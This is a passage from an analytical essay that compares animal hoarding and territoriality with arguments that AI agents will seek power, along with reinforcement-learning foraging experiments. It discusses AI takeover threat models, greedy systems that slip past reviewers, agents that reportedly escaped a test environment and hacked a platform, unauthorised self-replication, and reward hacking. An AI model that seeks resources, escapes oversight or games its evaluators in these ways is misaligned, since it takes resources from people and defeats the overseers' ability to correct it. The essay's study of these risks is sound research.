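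Some critics had argued that powerful AI systems would leave people alone because the universe has plenty of energy elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent could take that energy and ours as well, and would need a reason to stop, such as using more resources to take ours than it would gain. They think such a loss is implausible because a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. That seems right for an agent powerful enough to take what it liked, but if an agent has to spend resources on equipment or on overcoming resistance, the amount of sunlight alone doesn't show that it would gain more than it used.

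### Eat now or store?

Delgado and colleagues point out that food-storing animals are natural subjects for studying how animals weigh present against future rewards, because they can eat an item or store it. The invented example below uses the same choice to show how much the theorems depend on their assumptions.

An agent can take one reward now, or store its resources and later choose the best of k other rewards. All the values are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The discount factor for the wait is d, and the store survives until the agent needs it with probability s. If M is the best of the k later rewards, storing is worth d × s × M. The chance that the immediate reward is lower than that is also d × s × M, because the immediate reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value of M is k/(k + 1), so storing is optimal for a share

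d × s × k/(k + 1)

of reward functions. The last column of the table adds a cost of 0.2, which the agent pays whenever it stores.

| Later options (k) | No discounting or loss | d = 0.9, s = 0.6 | d = 0.9, s = 0.6, storing costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 27% | 11% |
| 2 | 67% | 36% | 17% |
| 3 | 75% | 41% | 21% |
| 10 | 91% | 49% | 29% |
| 100 | 99% | 53% | 33% |

With three later options and no discounting or loss, storing is optimal for 75% of reward functions, as the theorems would suggest. With moderate discounting and a 40% chance of losing the store, this falls to about 41%, so taking the reward now is optimal for most reward functions. If d × s, the discount factor times the chance of keeping the store, is a half or less, storing is not optimal for a majority of reward functions, however many later options there are.

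A 40% loss is not extreme for an animal. Willow tit caches would reach it in about 39 days at the 1.3% daily loss that Brodin measured. After 100 days, the surviving fraction s would be about 0.27. With three options, storing would then be optimal for only about 20% of reward functions, even without discounting.

Willow tits store food anyway, partly because a seed can be worth much more in winter than in autumn. In the example with three options, d = 0.9 and s = 0.6, doubling the value of the later rewards raises the share that favours storing from 41% to 80%. Reassigning rewards at random excludes this effect, because it makes later states no more valuable on average than earlier ones. The theorems therefore omit a strong reason to store as well as several reasons not to.

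### What the foraging models include

| | Turner and colleagues, shutdown result | Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Krakovna and Kramar | Foraging models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Unlimited, with no discounting | Only the final state matters | Discount factor must be high enough | A day, a winter or a lifetime |
| Loss of stores | No separate term | Unused resources never disappear | The agent can reach the later state with certainty | Theft, spoilage and forgetting |
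| Cost of acquiring | No separate term | The agent must get back what it invests | No separate term | Energy, time and danger |
| Competitors | Part of the environment | Part of the environment | Part of the environment | Steal, fight and adjust their behaviour |
| Value of having more | More end states win the count | Any improvement is enough | More states to revisit win by more | Usually shrinks with each addition |

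A Markov decision process can represent theft or injury as a chance of moving to a worse state. But the theorems then count versions of the process with the rewards reassigned, and they give the versions that reward injury as much weight as the others. A foraging model, by contrast, treats injury as bad for every animal.

A fixed s also oversimplifies theft. Rong and colleagues argue that red squirrels' losses depend on how much food there is. In a good seed year the competitors are full, so squirrels can keep their caches close together, while in a poor year they may need to spread them out. Thom and Clayton note that the risk lasts as long as the food stays hidden, so s also depends on when the owner returns. The best choices for an agent and its competitors then depend on each other. None of the theorems models this or includes freeloaders.

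Even an animal's discount factor is hard to determine. *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task* used choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones to predict when four monkeys would abandon a patch of food. The monkeys were much more patient in the patch than predicted. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* suggests one reason such predictions fail. A forager's present choice affects its later opportunities, so a model has to count all future rewards, not just the next one. For the same reason, a discount factor measured in one task may not reliably predict whether an agent will build up reserves in another.

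The theorems' own measure of power has diminishing returns. When rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, going from one option to two raises power by 0.17, but going from ten to eleven raises it by only 0.008. If acquiring each option meant losing 0.02, an agent trying to maximise its power minus these losses would stop at six, because the gain from a seventh would be smaller than the loss. A bird stops adding fat for the same reason. The theorems show that a larger set of options tends to be the better choice when acquiring it involves no loss, but they don't show how large a set an agent would acquire when there is one.

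### From useful to worth pursuing

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what the agent would pursue, much as Thorstad does, but puts more emphasis on the costs of pursuit. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but he probably won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that these costs would be low for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which the argument for power-seeking was supposed to avoid.

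To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow imagines a perfectly rational agent called Sia whose desires are random. In any single decision, she is equally likely to prefer either of two actions. When she has three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Gallow also finds that she tends to preserve her present desires and to choose actions that give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

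This result is mostly compatible with that of Turner and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. In the storing example with three options and no losses, the agent has four complete plans: take the reward now, or store and then choose one of the three later rewards. Each plan is best for 25% of reward functions, so none is best more often than another, but three of the four begin with storing. If thieves might empty the store, Gallow's tendencies conflict, because storing offers more choices later but leaves more to chance.

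Gallow also thinks the model should include an agent's preferences about what it does along the way. Suppose Sia wants to calculate the digits of pi. Taking over the world might give her more computing power, but she may not want to interrupt her calculations to do it. A model that describes only where she could end up would leave out that preference.

Thorstad uses the name Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for the stronger claim that many agents would go far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He objects that Turner and colleagues prove a different claim, about avoiding shutdown. An agent can prefer to stay on without wanting to take anything from anyone. Thorstad is right that Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources needs a separate argument. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give one, but only for an agent whose gains elsewhere outweigh whatever it cares about in the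 region it strips of resources. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much weight an AI agent would give to human welfare, which a theorem about arbitrary goals cannot determine.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that even a small weight may be enough to stop a nation-state that seeks power from obliterating its competitors.

Thorstad also objects to the counting. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, most reward functions favour going there, so designers could apparently make an agent safe by adding pointless options. A sensible agent would presumably treat Dreamland's states as one, because they are nearly all alike. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do in general.

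The storing example has the same weakness. It treats three later rewards as three options because their values are independent. If the rewards were three identical seeds, all worth the same to the agent, the share of reward functions that favour storing when there are no losses would drop from 75% to 50%. Anyone who applies the theorems therefore has to decide which states are really different, because the mathematics does not determine this.

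Even a sensible count of possible goals may be weak evidence of what a particular agent wants. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with these values swapped would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad might easily have become that person. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most ways of rearranging the values produce a criminal, yet Thorstad is no more dangerous than before. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection by excluding goals that don't fit the agent's training, but they still treat the remaining goals as equally likely, which is the step Thorstad doubts.

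### When power is a good predictor

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis without assuming that agents collect rewards at every step. His agents make a finite series of choices and care only about the final outcome. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that allows everything another does and more. If that position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept a small enough risk to get it.

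Gallow warned that defining power as an ability an agent gives up nothing to get makes its value trivial, because free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. Tarsney's stronger definition seems to avoid this problem. Candles help with only a few goals, so many agents would risk nothing for them, whereas every agent with real preferences would risk something for an ability that improves its prospects whatever it wants. Money and computing power come close to being such an ability, though Tarsney admits that treating them as one involves a good deal of idealisation.

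Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all such choices. Suppose an agent can choose between two positions, and there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, it can rule out any one outcome and make the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each.

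| | Can rule out one outcome | Can raise one outcome to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes only one outcome | 100% chance of an outcome it likes | 92% |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please should choose the first position, and a more demanding agent the second. Which position gives more power depends on the agent's goals, so nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about them. Schoener's two models of territory size gave conflicting predictions for much the same reason.

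Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts much more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Such an agent gives up very little by taking power, because it can then have nearly anything it might have chosen instead. It might still decline if its prospects were already very good or if the attempt required too much sacrifice. He expects the thesis to predict relatively little in a world of many competing agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power and seeking it is risky. Every animal in the foraging models lives in such a world.

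He doesn't think this makes the risk negligible, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be worrying. An agent might be averse to seeking power, but if we know nothing about its preferences, it seems just as likely to be attracted to power. Thorstad would presumably reply that we do know something about its preferences, because developers choose how to train the agent.

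One agent's power, in Tarsney's sense, also doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. If a group of friends ordering pizza would all accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney leaves open when an agent would then benefit from disempowering the others. Brown answered a narrower version of that question, for animals competing over a single resource, with the idea of economic defendability.

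## Are evolved animals a fair guide to trained AI?

Natural selection gave the willow tit its urge to store food, and no AI system has that kind of ancestry. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun concluded from this difference that people have little reason to fear power-hungry machines. Critics reply that an agent could work out for itself that resources are useful, or that a kind of natural selection already acts on AI systems.

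### Intelligence without instinct

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence helps an agent reach goals but doesn't supply them. Natural selection gave animals their goals, including survival, and built them into the nervous system as instincts. AI systems didn't evolve this way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. On this view, we expect intelligent machines to want power because intelligence helped our primate ancestors rise in rank and have offspring.

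Their evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. The two sexes presumably differ little in intelligence, so intelligence alone can't explain the fighting. But males also have more to gain from it because, like male sage grouse, they compete for matings that a strong male can keep from others. Female orangutans may not seek dominance because it would gain them little. If so, their behavior is evidence about incentives as much as instincts.

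Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a similar point about people. Few try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. So their usual lack of ambition doesn't show what they would do if power became easy to get.

Carlsmith also considers the objection that people seek power only because evolution favoured it in their ancestors. He replies that the case for power-seeking AI rests on instrumental convergence, not on the human example. Zador and LeCun argue that AI lacks a drive for dominance, but their article doesn't address instrumental convergence. An agent without that drive could still seek power as part of a plan.

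However, animals seem to hoard mostly because of an inherited urge. Their hoarding, such as a nutcracker hiding seeds, is therefore weak evidence that intelligent planners tend to accumulate resources.

Carlsmith takes one version of the objection more seriously. Developers, unlike evolution, can try to produce AI systems that don't seek power, and training will presumably penalise any power-seeking they observe. But a system with an accurate picture of the world would then have to keep passing over plans that would serve its objectives. Carlsmith suspects this would be hard to arrange, but leaves open that it might prove easy in practice.

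### Is competition among AI systems natural selection?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI is subject to natural selection. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated: individuals vary, their successors resemble them, and some variants leave more successors than others. None of these conditions requires genes. Developers make many different AI systems, base new models on old ones or on a rival's success, and abandon the models that fail.

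Hendrycks calls a trait selfish if it helps an AI system spread at people's expense, whether or not the system intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument with two examples of selfish systems, an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers and a system that helps people build more intelligent successors that they understand less well. Hendrycks expects competing companies to favour systems with fewer moral constraints, because a system that will break the law when nobody will notice has more options than one that never breaks it. Developers could select against selfish traits, but he thinks this may achieve little if it makes their systems less competitive and somebody else builds selfish ones.

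An invented market shows what this argument depends on. Suppose that half of all AI systems are greedy, meaning that they take more computing power than their tasks need. They get more done as a result, so in each round of replacement customers copy them 10% more often than the modest ones. After 20 rounds, 87% of systems are greedy. Now suppose that reviewers find and discard a fraction q of the greedy systems in every round. The ratio of greedy to modest systems then changes each round by a factor of

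1.1 × (1 − q),

so greed spreads only if reviewers catch fewer than about 9%. If they catch 20%, the greedy share falls to 7% after 20 rounds.

Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can't use them to predict whether greed will spread. We can't use them to predict which animals store food either. Natural selection shaped the great tit as thoroughly as the willow tit, but only the willow tit stores food. Selection generally favours behaviour that helps an animal reproduce, and whether accumulating anything helps depends on factors such as theft and the other food available.

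### Breeding AI like dogs

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions. But they object that these conditions cover dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild, while Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness fits only blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Breeders made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing those that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. Other breeders deliberately produced fighting dogs.

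By one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems meet this definition so far, because people decide which ones to develop, release and discard. Their traits therefore depend on what the breeders want. They could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to be lethal.

Competition between companies doesn't necessarily change this. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated it. The comparison is less reassuring for resource-seeking, because a plane crash harms the airline's customers, while the customer of an AI system that takes other people's computing power may benefit from the theft. Regulators or the victims would then have to apply the pressure that passengers apply in aviation.

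Boudry and Friederich think AI would turn feral if systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time or money. If the copies also varied, blind selection could take over. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this might produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Humans could also lose control without blind selection if a capable enough system designed its own successors.

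### The dispute in 2026

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels presented a new form of the evolutionary argument in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment. They consider even breeding risky. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect human control over their reproduction. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help the systems escape control.

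Boudry responds in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that being able to do something does not give a system a motive to do it. Chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. They do not behave like Omohundro's robot, which would rob banks to improve its game. But an ordinary chess program can only choose moves on a board, so playing better gives it no way to obtain a second computer. An agent that developers select for writing software and running commands acquires skills that would help it obtain one.

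Boudry also says that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. This leaves out reinforcement learning. The agent that collected keys and ignored the chests had apparently learned to seek keys for their own sake, though nobody had programmed it to do so and no population of agents had competed to survive.

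Müller and colleagues object that because people can copy and modify openly available models cheaply, many users and competitors do the selecting, and some select for traits such as evading filters. Boudry replies that dogs also had thousands of breeders, whose different tastes produced different breeds. He is right that this isn't blind selection, but deliberate selection offers little protection against a breeder who wants an aggressive animal.

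In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) added in *Reply to Boudry* that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. The invented market shows how this could matter. Suppose that reviewers can't detect the greed of 1% of the greedy systems at first, and that they catch 20% of the other greedy systems in each round. After 20 rounds, the greedy share of all systems has dropped from 50% to 13%, and the reviews seem to be working. After 50 rounds, 54% of all systems are greedy, nearly all of them undetectable. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in much the same way.

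The example assumes that reviewers learn nothing in 50 rounds, and Boudry and Friederich doubt that developers would miss such a gradual change for so long. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also points out that breeders judged dogs by their outward traits for millennia without understanding genetics. But Boudry and Friederich accept that a sufficiently aware AI system might study the criteria it is judged by and behave accordingly, which dogs couldn't do.

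Boudry's deeper objection is that today's models have no goals of the evolved kind. A gene for deceptive markings becomes more common if the deception works, but he thinks a deployed language model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This seems too strong, because a model that wins high ratings by misleading people may influence how developers train the next one. He also describes models as idle until someone prompts them. Readers of the essay replied that agents now pursue goals over longer periods, and cited an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent working through a long task can cause harm without an evolved drive, and the incident isn't evidence of one.

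The domestication argument also does not rule out an AI seeking resources as a step toward another goal. Boudry and Friederich set instrumental convergence aside as outside their paper's scope. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, a later version of his essay published in Quillette, Boudry says only that the idea rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

The two sides also disagree about how close feral AI is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to do so without authorisation. They don't consider this evolution, but think it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry expects that some systems will eventually go feral and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus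 software, which has lasted decades without a catastrophe. However, his paper with Friederich notes that most computer viruses have no source of variation. An AI agent that can rewrite its own code would have one, so viruses are an imperfect precedent.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeding and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators. They want a measurable test of how far a whole agent system, not just the model inside it, can evolve.

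### How does training differ from natural selection?

| | Natural selection | Breeding | Training an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common each gene is | How common each gene is | The parameters of one model |
| Who sets the criterion | Nobody | The breeder | The developer |
| Is survival rewarded? | Yes, if it leads to more offspring | Only in animals the breeder wants | Only if the task requires it |
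| Must the agent feed itself? | Yes | Usually not | No, the operator pays |
| What it learns from human text | Nothing | Nothing | Human habits, plans and rules |

Evolution selects among whole animals, while training mostly adjusts the parts of a single system. Developers and customers also choose between whole systems, but over far fewer rounds. Some training methods are closer to evolution. Carlsmith's example is AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft* and learned in a "league" of competing versions.

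Selection and training both act on results, so both can produce an agent whose goals merely correlate with the criterion for success. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but people want sex, safety and status, and many use birth control. Carlsmith describes a simulation in which artificial creatures evolved among trees that hid them from predators. They became so attached to the trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave. Selection couldn't remove this attachment because they had finished reproducing. A developer who sets exactly the right criterion may therefore still get an agent with the wrong goal.

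Whether training rewards survival or saving depends on the task. An agent that must keep running to finish a job gains by staying on, but money left over at the end adds nothing to its reward unless the developer counts it. If each attempt starts afresh, the agent can't save that money for the next one, unlike a squirrel that stores cones for winter. Longer tasks would give reserves more time to become useful. Carlsmith expects people to want agents that can run factories and companies, and he thinks training on tasks with many steps may produce agents with long-term objectives.

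An animal that runs out of energy dies, so every surviving lineage has some way of getting food. An AI agent uses electricity that somebody else buys. Its position would be closer to an animal's if it had to earn the money for its own computing time and stopped running when the money ran out.

*Instrumental succession* attributes much speculation about AI to a habit of assuming that it will behave like living things, even though engineers built AI and evolution shaped the human mind to serve reproduction. That is a fair warning, but a language model learns from text that evolved creatures wrote. It can pick up people's reasons for saving money, seizing land or lying, along with their objections to greed and theft. Boudry uses this learning from human text to explain apparent deception in language models, which he thinks are continuing the kind of story they have been given. Even if he is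 right, a model with access to a bank account could do damage while continuing a story about a thief. Training on text might make a model acquisitive in some settings and scrupulous in others, which would differ from a tit's urge to hide whatever food it doesn't finish.

### Which animal findings carry over?

Findings about when acquiring something is worthwhile carry over best. They depend only on a process that strengthens successful behaviour, or on an agent that can calculate what would succeed. Storing something that disappears before it can be used is a waste for both a chickadee and a trained agent. The same is true of defending a territory that takes more effort to defend than it returns. The measured quantities don't carry over, because the 17 minutes a day that a sunbird spends chasing can't be used to estimate the effort of guarding a server.

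Models of theft need more care when applied to AI, because in the wild a storer may have to do better than the neighbours that steal from it. Training usually rewards an agent for its own results, so it should learn to store whenever storing brings a net gain, even if freeloaders gain more. An agent that stores would also have to do better than the freeloaders if the reward depends on beating other agents, or if customers copy only the most successful systems.

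Evidence that animals can have a drive without understanding its purpose is also relevant, since training can produce habits in agents that don't understand them. But the particular triggers for animals' drives are not a guide to AI. An AI system has no reason to respond to short days, and unpredictable supplies should make it build up reserves only if shortages affected its results in training or it can foresee that they will matter. The link between fat and brain size doesn't carry over either, because it depends on bodies that have to carry both. The proportion of crows or tits that store food can't be used to estimate how many AI systems will accumulate resources, because the birds' habits reflect their own ancestry and surroundings.

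The limits on animal accumulation apply to AI agents only if accumulating has similar disadvantages for them. A great tit stops fattening because extra weight makes it easier for a sparrowhawk to catch, and a sunbird gives up a territory when it can no longer feed itself there. Stored credits don't physically burden an AI agent, and if it takes someone's server, the harm may fall entirely on that person. Unless the developer makes that harm count in training, or the agent cares about it for some other reason, the agent has no similar reason to stop.

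## When do reinforcement-learning agents hoard, defend or stop?

Several teams have built small simulated worlds in which agents learn to forage by reinforcement learning, usually starting from random movement. In a simulation, researchers can change how fast food grows, or how much an agent values the future, while keeping everything else the same.

### Two early games about apples

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, played by two agents. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed time. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself.

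After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples grew back slowly and where a removed rival stayed away longer. To see why, suppose that one apple appears every five steps and two agents share them equally. An agent that spends five steps aiming misses half an apple, then gains an extra 2.5 apples if its rival is away for 25 steps. But if apples appear faster than one agent can pick them, the agent gains nothing by removing its rival.

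This is Brown's economic defendability in a setting where an agent loses only time by defending. Sunbirds also stopped defending flowers rich in nectar. They abandoned very poor flowers too, but the Gathering agents have no reason to do the same, because they use no energy and can't starve.

Agents with larger neural networks fired more, apparently because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Some peaceful agents may therefore have lacked the skill to fight, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what more capable agents would do. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still uses the game, but with language models writing the code that controls the agents.

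Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, gave twelve agents a larger map to share. Apples grew back faster near other apples, and never grew back where agents had picked them all. The agents got better at finding apples for about 900 episodes, then became so quick that they stripped the map. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. Harvests recovered once the agents learned to remove one another with a beam, which left fewer of them picking at any time.

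In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It learned to keep the others out of part of the map, let the apples there grow back, and collected more than they did. An agent alone on a small map also learned not to take all the apples. Leaving an apple so that more will grow is worthwhile for an agent that will get to eat the new ones, but much less so if a rival will probably take them first.

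Much of this territorial behaviour arose because Perolat and colleagues gave one agent a weapon that the others lacked. They also tested maps with walls, where every agent had the weapon. Rewards were most unequal where each region had a single entrance, because an agent that learned to guard it could keep the others out. When one of these regions was richer, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance stayed ahead. With several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage. These experiments are better evidence for economic defendability, because the agents had equal abilities and only the map changed.

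### Growing food instead of gathering it

Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents that can change how much food there is. Four agents live on a grid with three kinds of plant. A worthless weed usually outcompetes the most rewarding plant, and a wild plant that gives a smaller reward appears at random. The agents can harvest plants, protect them, and carry and drop seeds and water. They get no reward for gardening itself. Each episode lasts 1,024 steps, or about 25 years of 40 steps each.

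The researchers varied the discount factor, which sets how much weight future rewards get in training, and how often the wild plant appeared. The agents learned to farm only when wild food was scarce and the discount factor was high. They cleared weeds in summer, spread seeds and water in winter, and moved around less than before.

In another run, wild food started out plentiful, became scarce and then became plentiful again. The agents took up farming during the shortage and kept farming after it ended. Agents that always had plentiful wild food never discovered farming, although it would have been more rewarding. Two groups in the same surroundings can therefore behave differently because of their histories. Farming was still the more rewarding choice after the shortage, so the farmers' persistence isn't evidence of a drive.

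With more than about five agents, farming failed because some ate the crop without helping to grow it. The break-even condition is enough to explain this, without the freeloader condition. Suppose a crop is worth five times the effort of growing it, and every agent is equally likely to harvest it. A planter among five agents gets back a fifth of the crop on average, which is just enough to break even, so with six agents it makes a loss. The agents learn only from their own rewards, so a planter would then stop planting even if it never compared itself with the freeloaders.

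Farming did spread through populations of up to 32 agents when Hamon and colleagues copied agents that earned enough and removed those that earned too little. They call this copying a firewall against cheaters. But copied farmers also start out knowing how to farm, so they don't have to discover it in a crowd. The experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

### Do agents get greedier when food is sparse?

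The agents in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) get no reward. They eat to keep up their energy, and those that keep it high for long enough produce offspring with slightly altered neural networks. Food spreads from places where some is already growing. The system collapsed in three of the five runs, and the researchers analysed one of the other two in detail.

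They took 50 agents from the end of that run and tested each one alone in small worlds with different amounts of food. Nine were more likely to eat food in sight when food was sparse, and the others showed no significant difference. In the world where these nine evolved, leaving dense food alone let it spread. But the researchers had turned regrowth off for the test, so waiting could not produce more food. The nine seem to have followed an inherited rule, much as a coal tit does when it hides a bitter nut.

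When the agents could reproduce during the test, the arrival of offspring made the group eat more, though the group later slowed down again. Sparse food and competitors thus both increased greed. This evidence comes from one run, so it shows that such a rule can evolve but not how often it does.

### Leaving food behind

An agent that can always use more food may still do better to leave some behind. According to the marginal value theorem, a standard result in foraging theory, a forager should leave a patch once its rate of gain there has fallen to the average rate it can achieve overall, counting travel time.

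Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this with an agent that moves between two patches. The reward on its nth step in a patch is

30e^(−0.01n),

so each step earns about 1% less than the one before. If the patches are x steps apart, the best length of stay is the n that maximises the total reward from the patch divided by x + n. This works out at 24 steps when the patches are three steps apart and 40 when they are nine apart. A step in the patch still earns 79% of the starting reward in the first case and 67% in the second. The agent should therefore leave long before the food runs out, and sooner when the next patch is close.

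DreamerV2 learns a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. It stayed for about the right time, though often slightly too long, as animals also tend to. An agent trained with PPO, a common model-free method, missed the best times by a wide margin and stayed longest where it should have left soonest.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to the world model. They may be right, but they averaged only three training runs for each program and didn't tune the programs. The farming agents also learned by PPO, and they worked for harvests that came a season later, so foraging for a delayed reward doesn't always require a world model.

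Fullness can also make an agent stop. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) put agents in a field of food and poison. Each agent's satiety ranges from 0 to 100 and falls steadily, and the agent dies if its satiety reaches 0. Its reward at each moment equals its satiety. Food adds 10 to 50 points, but anything above 100 is wasted, so an agent at 80 that eats a 50-point item wastes 30 points.

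Some agents had a direct reading of their satiety. When nearly full, they often paused in front of food and ate it later. They stood still for more than twice as long as agents without the reading, wasted less food and lived longer. The cap gave every agent the same reason to wait, but agents without the reading didn't learn to, even when they had a memory and could estimate their satiety.

In the Trading Game (Garbus and Pollack, 2023, *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*), four agents gather fruit and greens by day and sit around a campfire at night. Eating both foods together earns ten times as much as eating one. Agents with more food than they could eat sometimes gave some away by dropping it, since it was worth nothing to them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem makes no prediction about this kind of surplus.

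Around the campfire, agents began to leave food in return, and this developed into trade. They stood a step apart and took their offer back if a partner tried to cheat. In one run, an agent left food for a third agent that would otherwise have interfered with its trading. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, in which an animal lets another take food because the food isn't worth defending.

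The designers partly created the surplus, because they also rewarded agents for every new item they picked up, whether or not they ate it. They cleared all food from the ground each morning, so an agent could not have benefited from burying some for the next day.

### Rewards with a set point

Instead of waiting for an agent to learn when to stop, a designer can build a stopping point into the reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat reward as the satisfaction of bodily needs. Later work commonly writes it as

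reward = D_t − D_(t+1),

where D_t is the distance between the agent's internal state and its set point at step t. (Keramati and Gutkin call this distance a drive, which is narrower than the usual meaning.)

Suppose the set point is 100 units of energy and the agent has 60. Eating 30 units reduces the distance from 40 to 10, for a reward of 30. Eating another 30 takes the agent to 120, which increases the distance from 10 to 20, so the reward is −10.

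Over T steps, these rewards add up to D_0 − D_T, because the distances in between cancel. An agent therefore can't collect more reward than its starting distance from the set point, however much it eats. Without discounting, it would get the same total whether it returned to the set point quickly or slowly. With a discount factor below 1, time away from the set point reduces the total, so the agent should return by the shortest route. Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking this reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable.

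Agents can exploit a reward even when it is limited. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with agents that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents were rewarded for reaching the goal and for relieving three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs at once. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

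The agents had failed to learn the task, rather than found a better way to earn reward. Metoyer calculated that an agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75, and that some route to the goal earned more in every layout checked. The best strategy was to use the reset once or twice and then finish the task, but the agents' behaviour stayed close to random. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, they learned the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they learned it in only 3 of 20.

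A set point therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will meet its needs as the designer intended. It also limits only the quantity it applies to. An agent with a set point for energy might still stockpile food outside its body if the stock would help it recover from later shortages. Similarly, a target of 32 paperclips doesn't stop Bostrom's agent from endlessly checking them.

### How far ahead training looks

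Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor fired at their rivals more, except where apples were very abundant. In the invented example, the agent loses half an apple while aiming and gains 2.5 apples afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss discounted to the start is 0.49 apples and the gain is 2.1, so firing is worthwhile. With a factor of 0.8, the loss is 0.34 and the gain is 0.16, so it is not. The discounted loss and gain are equal at a factor of about 0.87.

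The same arithmetic helps explain the farming results. A harvest one year (40 steps) away keeps 96% of its value at a discount factor of 0.999, 67% at 0.99 and 1.5% at 0.9. Looking further ahead led agents to attack in one game and plant crops in the other, in both cases giving up some food now to get more later.

The discount factor affects which behaviour training strengthens. Training with a high discount factor could give an agent a habit of storing, even if the agent never works out what a store will be worth, just as natural selection gave impatient jays an urge to store food.

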